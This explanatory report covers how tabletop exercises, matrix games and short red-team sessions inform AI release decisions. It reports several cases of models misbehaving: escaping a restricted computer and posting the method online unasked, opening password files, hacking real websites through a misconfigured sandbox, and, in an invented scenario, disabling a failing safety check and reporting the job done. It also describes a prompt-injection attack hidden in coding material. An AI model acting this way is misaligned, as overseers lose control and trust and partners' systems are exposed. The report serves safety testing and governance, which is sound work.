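# Tabletop and red-team exercises in high-stakes AI release decisions

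## What is being decided, and which exercises can inform it?

Tabletop exercises and red-team exercises are short, structured ways of testing people, plans or machines before something goes wrong. Armed forces, emergency services and computer-security teams have used them for decades. AI companies now use them to inform one of their hardest decisions, whether to let people use a powerful new model (a trained AI system such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude). A release decision is a choice to hold a model back, withdraw it, or make it available inside the company, to selected users or to the public. The people deciding sometimes have days and sometimes only hours, and they never know everything they would like to about the model.

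### The options, and which of them a company can undo

People often talk about release as a choice between open and closed. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) rejects this as a false dichotomy, and the usual map of the ground in between comes from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access:

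- fully closed
- gradual or staged
- hosted, where users reach the model through a website or app
- access through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model
- downloadable
- fully open, where the developer also publishes the training data and code

At the last two levels, other people have the model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

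Companies now start making release decisions well before outsiders get access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff and systems) and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Anthropic took a similar path with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. Staff gained general access on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review, according to the model's system card (2026), which is Anthropic's published report on its testing, abilities and risks. A small number of partners then received the model for defensive security work. Anthropic did not put it on general sale, and noted that its safety framework (its published rules on risk) had not required that restriction.

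OpenAI planned the same intermediate step for its Astra model, offering it first to a limited group, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*. A company can also use two options for the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model under two names: Fable, with strong safeguards, for all users, and Mythos, for organisations that apply for access and pass a check.

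A company can also hold back a model or withdraw one it has already released. OpenAI reports that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. Companies do not always initiate withdrawals. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, mentions that government directives led to the removal of earlier Fable and Mythos models.

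| Option | Who can use the model | What the company can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Training and testing teams | Everything except the lost time |
| Internal deployment | The company's staff and systems | Access, but not what the model has already done |
| Restricted access | Chosen partners, through a hosted service | Access, one partner at a time |
| Public hosted release | Anyone who signs up | Access or single features, at a cost to customers who rely on them |
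| Published weights | Anyone who downloads them | Nothing that others have already copied |
| Withdrawal | Nobody, or only a remaining few | The withdrawal itself, since the company can restore service |

The biggest difference in the table is between a hosted model and published weights. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls. The governance literature calls this structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as a controlled interface through which the developer can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) says that after an unexpected problem, the developer can block particular users, limit how often anyone uses the model, switch off features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. It adds that these measures are largely unenforceable for models with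 public weights.

Arrangements between hosting a model and publishing its weights give a developer less control than they appear to. A developer can give the weights only to approved researchers, but Solaiman points out that researchers share files within their own circles. Staged release can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later. OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 went more smoothly. The company released four versions of increasing size over nine months and studied possible harms in between. It couldn't take back a version once it was published, but it kept control of the larger ones until it decided to release them.

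A hosted release isn't fully reversible either, even though the developer can switch the model off. Customers build products on the model, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend agreeing on fallback arrangements with them in advance. Switching the model off also doesn't undo harm that has already happened. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to break out of a restricted computer. It did, and then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, says that the ability to reverse a release helps with risks that grow gradually, but much less with sudden, severe harm.

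The main concern therefore differs by release option. The Forum notes that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes serious only with wide access, so a company can examine it close to public release. A model that takes unexpected actions on its own, or deceives its testers, can do damage while only employees use it, so before internal deployment the company mainly needs to examine how the model might behave inside the company's systems. Before publishing the weights, the company must ask what outsiders could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

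### Who recommends and who decides

In a large AI company, the people who test a model seldom decide whether to release it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the clearest public account of who does. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and recommends release, further testing, or different conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides whether to release the model and accepts the remaining risk. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. The framework lets leadership decide without the advisory group's advice, so the group cannot block a release by withholding it.

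OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet legal requirements, still refers readers to those rules. The rules may change, because the company was preparing a new version of the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic's specialists send their findings to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who determines how a new model changes the company's overall assessment of risk. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar division of roles among its members. It says the division lets testers judge safety with less pressure from the project's schedule, and that naming a decision-maker prevents a situation where so many people share responsibility that nobody is accountable. Exercise participants therefore usually produce advice, which someone who did not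 take part may act on.

### Three kinds of exercise

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people play roles and decide what to do as a scenario unfolds. The form comes from emergency planning. EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site, describes informal meetings in which an emergency team discusses its members' roles and responses, usually with a facilitator's help. In an exercise about an AI release, one person might play the chief executive, another the head of security and a third a regulatory official. The facilitator introduces new information (called injects), such as a call from a journalist or a report of misuse. The exercise is meant to explore how people and institutions would act. It can reveal that two managers each believe the other has authority to shut the service down, or that nobody has agreed what evidence would justify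 doing so.

A matrix game is a role-playing game in which players argue for what happens next, and stronger arguments get better odds of success. Suppose the player for a rival company announces that the rival will publish its model's weights within a week, and gives three reasons why this would work. Other players give reasons why it would not. The facilitator weighs the two sides, sets the odds and rolls dice, and the result becomes a fact for the next round. A matrix game suits questions about plausible chains of events, especially when several parties respond to one another and no one has data on how they would behave. It produces a set of storylines with the reasons behind them. The odds are based on the players' arguments, not on measured frequencies.

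A red-team session is a time-limited attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that the company knows about weaknesses before it decides. The attackers might word a request for help with a weapon in fifty ways to disguise it, or give the model a chance to copy files it should not touch. The session produces a record of what the model does under attack. In the two role-playing exercises, the model normally takes no part, and the scenario's author decides how it behaves. If the author wrongly assumes that the safeguards hold, even a good discussion will not expose the mistake.

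The phrase "red team" has two meanings. In computer security and in most AI writing, a red team attacks a system, which can include the model, the filters around it or the environment that contains it. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its strongest models try to escape the company's sealed research environment and reach the internet. In military and intelligence planning, a red team may instead challenge a plan by looking for weak assumptions, arguing the opponent's case and asking what would have to be true for the plan to fail. A group could do that to a release plan without touching the model. Both activities are useful, but "the red team found no serious problems" means very different things in a memo depending on which one took place. Below, "red-team session" always means an attack on a model or its safeguards.

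### Months ahead, or hours before

Companies can hold an exercise to prepare people for future decisions or to inform one that is imminent. The two purposes call for different exercises, largely because organisations and models change at different speeds. Findings about who has authority, or how long it takes to reach the security team at a weekend, will probably still hold in three months, but findings about a model may no longer hold after the next round of training. Anthropic adjusted the training of Claude Mythos Preview several times after seeing bad behaviour, and nearly all the significant incidents it recorded involved earlier versions. Evidence for an imminent decision has to come from the snapshot (the saved version of the model) that the company plans to release, or from one very close to it.

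Preparation matters because some gaps take longer than a few hours to close. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers decide in advance what events trigger a restriction, who may order it and what customers will use in the meantime. In their example, an imagined company relaxes a limit on use and then learns that a political group is running a destabilisation campaign with its model. The security manager follows a prepared plan, under which the company reimposes the limit but exempts emergency services and other critical customers it has already listed. A company without such a list would have to cut off those customers too, or let the misuse continue while it decided whom to exempt.

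OpenAI has built a control that can stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. When the control is this fast, the time people take to give the order matters more. Engineers can time the control, but only a rehearsal with the people involved will give an idea of how long they would take to give the order.

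In its 2025 framework, OpenAI gave safety drills lower priority because it expected continuous red-teaming and safeguard testing to be more durable. Those methods are a reasonable way to learn about safeguards, but they do not replace practice for the people who must decide what to do when a safeguard fails.

Preparation also improves later exercises. After its 24-hour review, Anthropic concluded that it should have rehearsed its tests on an earlier snapshot to find faults in the set-up. If a team spends the first five hours of a one-day session repairing its tools, it has much less time for testing.

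### Benchmarks and long evaluations

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so a company can use it to compare a new model with one it has already released. The Frontier Model Forum reports that such comparisons take days and are often enough for modest improvements. Red-teamers can follow up an odd reply, change their approach and find a weakness that no one had thought to write into a test. Because red-teamers adapt as they go, two sessions with different attackers are hard to compare. Under OpenAI's framework, automated tests cover every model within its scope, and "deep dives", which may include red-teaming by human experts, check whether the automated results are right.

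Longer evaluations can answer questions that a session lasting hours cannot. The Forum describes tests, lasting from a few days to a couple of weeks, for specific skills that would remove an obstacle to serious harm. It also describes simulations of whole threats. In one, beginners attempt a stand-in for dangerous laboratory work, some with the model's help and some without, and researchers compare their success. Such a study needs enough participants for a fair comparison, and the Forum considers it too expensive to repeat for every model.

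Some projects that share the name or aims of a red-team session give investigators months of access, which leaves far more time for rare behaviour to appear. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* records that more than 100 outside testers, working in 45 languages, had access to successive snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before its release. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports a plan for six people from the evaluation group Apollo Research to work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to training records and staff as well as models.

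### An invented case

Suppose a company plans to give 40 business partners hosted access to a new coding model on Monday. On Friday evening, an employee reports that the model, when asked to fix a small bug, opened a file of passwords it did not need. One of the partners runs hospital software. There are rumours that a rival will soon publish the weights of a similar model.

A red-team session on Monday's snapshot can test whether the model will try to get passwords again and whether it will use them. The team can start that night. It should vary the task, leave different credentials within reach and record every attempt, including those where the model behaves well.

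A tabletop exercise can examine what the company would do if a partner reported the same thing next Wednesday, including who would cut off access, who would phone the hospital supplier, and whether that supplier has a fallback. Ideally the company ran this exercise in the spring. If it did not, two hours on Saturday with the people who would be on duty could still reveal a missing phone number or an unclear chain of command.

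A matrix game could help the company think through what the rival might do. Players representing the rival, the partners, a government agency and a criminal group could argue about what would happen if the company waited a month. They might find that a delay gives attackers an advantage only if the rival publishes first, and the company would then know to check the rumour that the rival is about to publish.

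A benchmark can show by Monday whether the new model writes better code than the old one. None of these methods will measure how often the model misbehaves over months of ordinary work. If the decision depends on that rate, the company can postpone the launch, or release the model first to three partners whose access it can cut off and wait to include the hospital supplier.

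## How is a tabletop exercise or matrix game about a release built and run?

An exercise about a release starts from a decision that someone has to make, such as whether to give access on the 22nd to all 40 partners or only some. A question this specific largely settles who has to take part and how many weeks the scenario should cover. A broad goal such as "explore the risks of our new model" gives the designer no reason to leave anything out. The designer also needs to know who will read the result, by when, and which options that person would seriously consider.

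Elizabeth Bartels, a policy analyst at the research organisation RAND, offers a rule of thumb in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (2016) that a wargame is the wrong tool if the answer you want is a number. This applies to matrix games, which are a type of wargame. How often a model leaks private data is a matter for testing, but a game is a good way to explore whether the company's managers agree on how much leaking is too much. Bartels adds that games help most while people are still unsure how to approach a problem, because ideas that emerge after everyone has settled on a plan come too late to change it. For a release, that means running the game before the company has promised anyone a date.

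### How the purpose shapes the design

Two exercises about the same release can need opposite rules, depending on what the sponsor wants to learn. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) summarises a review by Bartels (2020) that divides policy games into four types on this basis. The release examples below are invented.

A system exploration game draws out how experts think a problem works and how it may develop. A company could use one to examine what would happen if it published a model's weights. The designer invites people who know different parts of the subject, keeps the rules loose and leaves time for disagreement, since the company mainly wants to hear their reasoning.

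An alternative conditions game compares the decisions people make in different circumstances. One group might learn of a worrying test result three weeks before launch, and another three hours before. Everything else has to stay the same, including the wording of the briefs and the minute each inject arrives. Even then, with only two groups, a difference in their decisions may come from the people in them.

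Designers use an innovation game to find options that nobody has proposed. If managers cannot decide whether to launch or delay, the designer can leave both options out of the brief, bring in people from outside the project and collect several proposals before anyone criticises them.

An evaluation game judges what participants do against a standard. For example, if the company's plan says that staff can cut off a partner within 30 minutes, observers can time them. The company has to write down the standard before play begins, or the observers will be tempted to fit it to what they saw.

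It is hard to serve all of these purposes in one afternoon. A facilitator who cuts off a discussion to keep to the timetable makes it easier to compare groups, but may lose the new ideas that an innovation game is meant to produce.

### The simulated review panel of 2019

In early March 2019, soon after OpenAI began its staged release of GPT-2, it held a dinner for members of the AI community with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together AI companies and other organisations. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that the guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. They considered whether to publish the research paper, code, training data and trained model for a hypothetical advance that people might misuse. One of the Partnership's working groups later ran the same simulation at a meeting.

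The scenarios involved major breakthroughs in generating video, in finding software weaknesses automatically, and in conversation and reading comprehension. The software scenario closely resembles the problem Anthropic faced seven years later with Claude Mythos Preview.

Participants raised many of the usual risk-assessment factors: how likely and how serious misuse would be, what resources it would take, how well anyone could prevent it, and what the world would lose through delay. They also asked whether the good uses could be separated from the bad ones. Timing complicated the discussion because other laboratories might be close to the same result, so refusing to publish might only delay it by months or years. Several participants added that large projects are hard to keep secret, and that a leak can push an organisation into publishing before it is ready.

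This moved the discussion from whether to publish towards what a delay could achieve. Participants borrowed the idea of responsible disclosure from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw gives the software's maker time to fix it before announcing it. They asked how much notice defenders would need, and whether a small number of central organisations could put the defences in place. Leibowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits, because few software bugs have effects as widespread as the arrival of synthetic video. Many participants also thought it easier to reduce misuse when designing a project than after finishing it, and a panel that meets the week before launch is too late to influence the design.

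After the dinner, the organisers surveyed 20 AI researchers. One group thought openness remains best in almost all cases, another thought review before publication might be useful, and a third favoured sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field did restrict publication, laboratories should follow common rules.

The organisers call the sample unscientific, and people who accept an invitation to such a dinner probably care more about the subject than most researchers do. The published account does not give the size of each group or record what any panel decided. It also describes a single decision, with no later rounds to test it against a leak or a rival's release. The exercise is therefore more useful as a list of questions for a real review panel than as evidence of what such a panel would choose. In Bartels's terms, it was closest to system exploration. To compare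 the three technologies properly, the organisers would have needed to give each scenario to several similar groups and record every verdict in the same way.

### From roles to debrief

Companies already run many tabletop exercises on computer security, and a release exercise can copy much of their structure. *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) lists the usual roles, which include a facilitator, an incident commander who leads the response, staff from security, communications, legal and human resources, and a senior leader who can make high-stakes decisions. An exercise about a release also needs someone who knows the model's test results and someone who can speak for its users.

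In a tabletop exercise about a company's own procedures, people should mostly play their own roles, since the company wants to know what they would do. In a matrix game, most players take someone else's role. Bartels considers this very instructive because players learn about the interests and problems of parties they normally see only from outside.

Each player needs a brief, which Major Tom Mouat of the UK Defence Academy, who has run matrix games since 1988, recommends keeping to a single accurate page. He also advises giving people their roles before they read the scenario. *Kazhdyy Gorod*, Professional Wargaming's beginners' guide built around unrest in an invented post-Soviet city, is a good model for the contents. Its briefs describe the character, what the character thinks of the others, and three objectives that are hard to achieve together. The mayor, for example, wants to keep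 the protests from disrupting the city, to protect his family and to remain mayor.

A brief about an AI model should separate what testers have found from what the scenario's author has made up. A statement such as "The filters block requests for malware" could be either, and players will base decisions on it for hours.

The designer has to decide how long each turn lasts for the players and how much time it covers in the story. A turn in *Kazhdyy Gorod* covers about a week, in which the mayor can ask the capital for reinforcements and be promised them, but the troops will almost certainly not arrive. Mouat (2020) writes in *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* that players tend to forget such delays. In a game about a release, someone will want to retrain the model within a few days, so the facilitator needs to know beforehand how long retraining takes.

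Facilitators can release injects on a schedule or when a player asks for information. In the security exercises that Hays and White describe, a player may say she would check the firewall's records, and the facilitator then reveals what they contain. If nobody asks, the team may never learn that an intruder has a second way in. That omission may be the most useful lesson when the team discusses the exercise afterwards. It helps to write beside each inject the decision it is meant to test, and to drop any inject that tests none.

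Someone also has to adjudicate, or decide what follows from the players' actions. In a simple tabletop exercise, the facilitator announces the result. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that the shortest format, the decision game, often needs no adjudication because players answer questions about a situation and then discuss their answers. Facilitators sometimes have to change the rules or the scenario during play. Bartels advises them to tell the players why, and cites Millennium Challenge, an American military wargame whose players lost trust in it after the organisers changed the rules without a clear justification.

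One person should do nothing but take notes. For each action, the notes should include the time, the reasons people gave, which of those reasons the facilitator rejected, and the result. They should also cover private deals between players, including those that failed. Facilitators who intend to keep records may still fail to do so. Those running Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build advanced AI, completed their record form for only 17 of 43 games.

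In the debrief, players drop their roles, so an engineer who has spent two hours playing a ruthless competitor can say what she really believes about the launch. Hays and White call this retrospective the key deliverable of a tabletop exercise. The debrief should end with named people agreeing to fix or check specific things.

An exercise takes much longer to prepare than to play. The US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency suggests at least three months of planning, and Hays and White say an outside firm usually charges $30,000 to $50,000. A company with only a day to decide must use a scenario it has already prepared or a very simple one.

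### How a matrix game works

Chris Engle, an American game designer, invented the matrix game in 1988. Wargaming Miscellany's *28 years later my small part in early* (2016) traces its first outline to his article in the May 1988 issue of the magazine *The Nugget*. Some guides give the date as 1992, when Engle published a fuller version. He disliked rules full of numbers, which left out things such as culture and belief. The game is named after its original "matrix" of cue words, which prompted players' arguments but which players have since dropped.

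Engle's *free engle matrix games* describes a common form of matrix game in which a player states an action, its result and three reasons why it happens. Mouat asks for a measurable result. "We put pressure on the rival" is too vague to judge, but "we persuade two of the rival's customers to sign with us this month" will do. If nobody objects, the action succeeds.

Each player gets one action per turn, so they must choose what matters most. A player may argue that almost anything happens, including to other players' staff. For example, the rival cannot give orders to the company's engineers, but can argue that they are exhausted and miss a fault. Nobody may argue that another player agrees to something, because that player is there to answer. Players negotiate between turns. A successful action stays in effect until someone successfully argues that it stops.

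One common way to settle a disputed action is to roll two six-sided dice. Each good reason in favour adds one to the roll, each good reason against subtracts one, and the action succeeds if the total is 7 or more. If the reasons balance, the chance of success is 58%, because 21 of the 36 possible rolls total at least 7.

| Balance of accepted arguments | Lowest roll that succeeds | Ways to roll it, out of 36 | Chance |
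|---|---|---|---|
| Two against | 9 | 10 | 28% |
| One against | 8 | 15 | 42% |
| Even | 7 | 21 | 58% |
| One in favour | 6 | 26 | 72% |
| Two in favour | 5 | 30 | 83% |
| Three in favour | 4 | 33 | 92% |

Professional Wargaming describes an example in which a police chief tries to disperse protesters in an industrial district. He gives four reasons why he should succeed, including experienced officers and light armoured vehicles, and the facilitator accepts them all. The other players raise two objections, which the facilitator finds rather weak and counts as one. That leaves a net three in favour, so the attempt fails only on a roll of 2 or 3. If it did fail, the objections would explain why.

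### What the odds mean

These percentages are exact odds for the dice, but they have little to do with how likely the events are in the real world. Every action starts with a 58% chance of success, which is deliberately set above even to keep the story moving. A player who claims that the model copies itself to an outside server therefore starts with the same chance as one who issues a press release. The chances differ only if the facilitator accepts more reasons for one action than for the other, or refuses more reasons against it. If a group reports an 83% chance that a rival will publish first, it has only found two more good reasons for that outcome than against it.

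One roll does not show that a plan would work. The website opanalytics.ca describes the method as a form of consensus because the players accept the umpire's odds as reasonable and the dice then determine one outcome. Any complete storyline is only one of many possible ones. If six actions in a row each have a 72% chance of success, the probability that all six succeed is about 14%. As Mouat suggests, a group with a whole day can learn more by playing twice, with people in different roles the second time.

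For serious analysis, Mouat prefers to have each participant privately choose a card showing how likely they think the action is to succeed. Everyone reveals their cards together. The facilitator takes the most common or the middle value, briefly discusses the outliers and rolls dice against that value. Numbers are also less ambiguous than words, which people interpret very differently. According to *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (Mouat, 2025), English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30% chance. The spread of the cards is worth recording, because a middle value of 50% represents nobody's opinion if half the group says 10% and the other half says 90%.

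The British defence laboratory Dstl is more doubtful. It often uses matrix games and values them for defining a problem, but its *Beyond the Matrix* (2023) warns that the cards can reinforce groupthink. Both views are reasonable, because choosing in private stops people copying the most senior person at the table but doesn't help when everyone shares the same mistaken belief. Mouat allows a panel of experts to decide technical points, and whether a particular attack gets past a model's filters is clearly one. If test results exist, the facilitator should use them.

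Dstl also finds that facilitators' quick judgements vary, so they may treat two similar actions differently in the same game. Equal turns also distort the game, because a criminal gang looks much more powerful than it is when it and a government each get one action a week. In response, Dstl built a more structured game called Contested, in which players choose from a long list of actions and a booklet gives the chances and effects of each. This makes games easier to compare and lets outsiders inspect the assumptions. The drawback for AI is that someone has to write the booklet before knowing what the next model can do.

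### An invented three-hour game

The company from the earlier example wants to give 40 business partners hosted access to a coding model. Suppose the launch is still three weeks away and nobody has yet seen the model open a password file. The chief executive wants advice on whether to launch to all the partners, launch to a few or wait.

Six people play five roles, and a facilitator and a note-taker join them:

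- The company, played by the real launch manager and the real deputy head of security. They want to launch on time, avoid a serious incident and keep their largest customers.
- A hospital software supplier, one of the 40 partners. It is short of programmers and cannot afford an outage.
- A rival developer, which wants to publish the weights of its own coding model first.
- A government cyber-security agency, which wants early warning of serious flaws but has few staff to act on it.
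- A criminal group, which wants money and is in no hurry.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00–0:20 | Players read their briefs, write down privately what they would advise, and try one practice argument |
| 0:20–1:20 | Turns 1 to 3, covering the three weeks before launch |
| 1:20–1:30 | Break, with time for private deals |
| 1:30–2:30 | Turns 4 to 6, covering the three weeks after the planned date |
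| 2:30–3:00 | Debrief out of role, and a second private recommendation |

Each 20-minute turn gives every role three minutes to act and leaves five minutes for consequences and negotiation. The schedule is tight, since Mouat usually allows up to 30 minutes a turn, but many actions will be quick because nobody objects to them and they need no dice roll. Mouat recommends at least six turns, enough for two rounds of action, reaction and counter-action, so that players have to deal with the consequences of their earlier actions.

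The first inject comes at the start of turn 2. Testers report that in 2 of 150 trial tasks, the model switched off a failing safety check instead of repairing the code, and reported the job as done. The company must decide whether to investigate, tell its partners or carry on. The second inject comes a turn later, when a journalist who has learned the launch date asks whether hospitals are involved. It tests whether publicity changes the plan. The rival's release isn't an inject, because a player controls the rival and may choose a different time.

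Suppose the company launches to all 40 partners. In turn 4, the criminal group announces that it will use a stolen partner login to search the hospital supplier's software for a flaw, and will find one. Its player gives three reasons: there are now 40 logins to steal, the model reads code well, and many partners have weak passwords. The facilitator treats the weak passwords as part of the first reason, so two reasons count. The deputy head of security objects that the company watches for unusual use, which counts as one reason against. With one net reason in favour, the group needs a 6 or higher. It rolls an 8 and succeeds.

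The third inject opens turn 5. The hospital supplier's system has gone down after an update that the model partly wrote, and the supplier wants to know within the hour whether to stop using the model. The facilitator has a second version of the inject ready, in which a different partner has the outage, in case the company has left the hospital supplier out of the release. The players cannot tell whether the model's code or an intruder caused the failure. They look for a way to cut off one partner, find none in their brief, and shut the service down for all 40 partners.

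In the debrief, the facilitator asks which parts of the story rest on facts about the real company. The launch manager isn't sure whether engineers can cut off a single partner. The deputy head of security admits that nobody has tested the monitoring on partner accounts, although the dice treated it as a point in the company's favour. Both doubts are useful however the dice fell, since staff can settle them in a day or two. The chief executive then receives this page:

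> **Coding model: access for partners on the 22nd**
>
> We advise giving ten partners access on the planned date, leaving out the hospital supplier, and deciding about the other partners two weeks later. Five of the six players support this. The sixth, who played the hospital supplier, would delay the launch for everyone because an intruder could use any partner's login. Before the game, four of the six favoured launching to all 40 partners.
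>
> In the game, a partner's system failed and nobody could tell within an hour whether our model had caused it. We shut off all 40 partners because we did not know how to shut off just one.
>
> Three things should happen before launch:
>
> - Engineering confirms by Wednesday that it can cut off a single partner, and measures how long that takes.
> - Security tests whether our monitoring notices a stolen partner login.
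> - Each partner agrees to label code that the model writes and names someone we can call at night.
>
> If engineering cannot cut off a single partner, we would wait.
>
> This advice is based on one three-hour game with six players, none of whom works for a hospital supplier. The scenario's author invented the model's behaviour, including the two faulty tasks, and dice settled 14 of the 30 actions. We cannot tell from the game how likely an outage or a break-in is.

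### The same game in one hour

In a one-hour session, ten minutes each for the briefing and the debrief leave 40 minutes for play, enough for two turns. The company could launch in the first and discover the outage in the second, but the game would end before anyone dealt with it. The short format mostly cuts into the time for playing out consequences, which are the main reason to play a matrix game instead of holding a meeting.

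Other steps get worse too. Players who skim their briefs will probably fall back on stereotypes, such as a reckless rival or an obstructive official. The facilitator has to cut objections short, so the odds depend even more on one person's opinion. Without the break, players lose the chance to make private deals. If play overruns, the debrief shrinks, and the notes record what happened but few of the reasons. The doubt about monitoring could easily go unnoticed, since it came up only when someone asked what was real.

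A company with only one hour would do better to run a decision game than a matrix game. According to ShadowBox Training's *Matrix Games*, a decision game can take half an hour, while a matrix game needs at least a couple of hours. The facilitator could describe the outage and give the launch manager, the security deputy and an engineer five minutes to write down, separately, what they would do and whom they would call. They would compare and explain their answers, and then the facilitator would change one fact, such as the time of day, and ask again. Even without dice or anyone playing a rival or the criminals, the group would have a good chance of discovering that it doesn't know how to cut off a single partner. But it would learn almost nothing about how a competitor's release might push the company into launching early.

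A shorter game still takes nearly as much preparation, because somebody has to write a believable situation. Dstl designed Contested partly for crises, with materials that people can use without a gaming expert. An AI company could keep a similar set ready, with standing role briefs, a blank record form and a few injects. On the day, the facilitator would add a page on what testers know about the new model and pick the inject that best fits the decision.

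## How does a red-team session of a day or less work?

A day is too short to look for every kind of fault in a model, so much of the planning for a red-team session goes into deciding what to leave out.

The main public example is a 24-hour review that Anthropic carried out in February 2026 and described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The steps are easier to follow if we start with the invented weekend case, in which a coding model has opened a password file and is due to go to 40 business partners on Monday.

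### Choosing the worst outcomes

The team starts with the events that would do the most damage after release, then works back to behaviour that someone could observe within a few hours. For the coding model, it might check whether the model uses a password that nobody gave it, sends a partner's data outside the partner's systems, or hides its actions from the user. The team can leave less harmful problems, such as clumsy code and rude replies, for later.

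Before a public release, the list should also cover misuse by outsiders. Claude Fable 5 went on general release in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes attacks on Fable 5's safeguards against computer crime by several groups, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's own red team and members of the public competing for rewards. Anthropic concluded that breaking those safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible.

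The team should start by writing down which results would stop the launch, just as an evaluation game should start with a written standard.

### Testers and access

For the weekend session, the company needs a security engineer, someone who knows how partners will use the model, and several people who are good at making models misbehave. Outside testers are less likely to share the developer's assumptions, but the company must have their contracts and accounts ready before the weekend.

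The testers need the right version of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that outside evaluators may receive a version trained to refuse harmful requests, a version without that training, or both. The version without it better shows what the model can do, while the version trained to refuse is closer to what users will get.

Even the finished model may be only part of the product. When Fable 5.1's filters detect a request that might involve hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, attacked this arrangement by hiding malicious instructions in material the model would read during coding tasks. About 57% of the attempts succeeded, but none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. All the successes came through replies from the older model, so testers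 who examined only the new one would have missed the weakness. A further layer of protection cut the success rate to about 13%.

Testers also have to make sure the session itself cannot do any harm. Cyber-security tests usually run without the safeguards that protect the public, so the sealed test environment has to contain the model. In one set of tests, Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that the model had this access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites. He points out that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

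Anthropic paused its evaluations, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automatic check that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A team with one weekend can at least confirm that its test machines have no route to the internet, and leave fake passwords on them instead of real ones.

### Running the tests at the same time

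The weekend team cannot afford to wait for one test to finish before it starts the next. A possible timetable is:

| Time | Work |
|---|---|
| Friday, 20:00–22:00 | Agree on the three outcomes and on what would stop the launch; check the test machines |
| 22:00–24:00 | Try every test on last month's snapshot and repair what breaks |
| Saturday, 00:00–08:00 | Run several hundred automated coding tasks on Monday's snapshot, with false passwords in different places |
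| 08:00–14:00 | Three pairs of people attack the model, each pair taking one outcome |
| 14:00–17:00 | Read the worst records and repeat any surprising result |
| 17:00–19:00 | Judge how serious each finding is |
| 19:00–20:00 | Write one recommendation |

Human attackers get six of the 24 hours. The two hours set aside for the rehearsal are worth keeping, even though the attackers could use them, because a faulty test can produce a result that looks normal. Gray Swan discovered that some of its earlier runs, labelled as tests of Claude models without extended reasoning, had left the reasoning switched on. Anthropic corrected the results in a later system card. A company that launches on Monday may not find such a mistake until customers are using the model.

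### Judging severity and making one recommendation

Suppose the model opens the false password file in 9 of 300 overnight tasks, and in one of them uses a password to log in to another system. That login is more serious than the other eight cases together because it could expose a partner's data. The testers should repeat the task with small changes to find out what triggers the behaviour. They also need to ask whether the company's normal controls would have stopped the login, and whether anyone could undo the damage.

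A finding with minor consequences can still cast doubt on earlier tests. During outside testing of Fable 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. The partner investigated and found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same flaw.

The team should not average its findings, because eleven clean results do not offset one case in which the model breaks into a partner's system. If a test failed to run, the team should treat it as missing evidence and name it in the recommendation.

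METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, made clear how far readers could rely on its conclusions from a quick test of Mythos 5. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the tasks could not establish one. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It said this judgment rested partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic, and that a more confident assessment would take more time, tests and information.

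### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Anthropic used to let its staff work with a new model snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. An early version could then run commands and edit code on company systems without a separate review. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic became worried about this practice. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its infrastructure or act against the company from inside.

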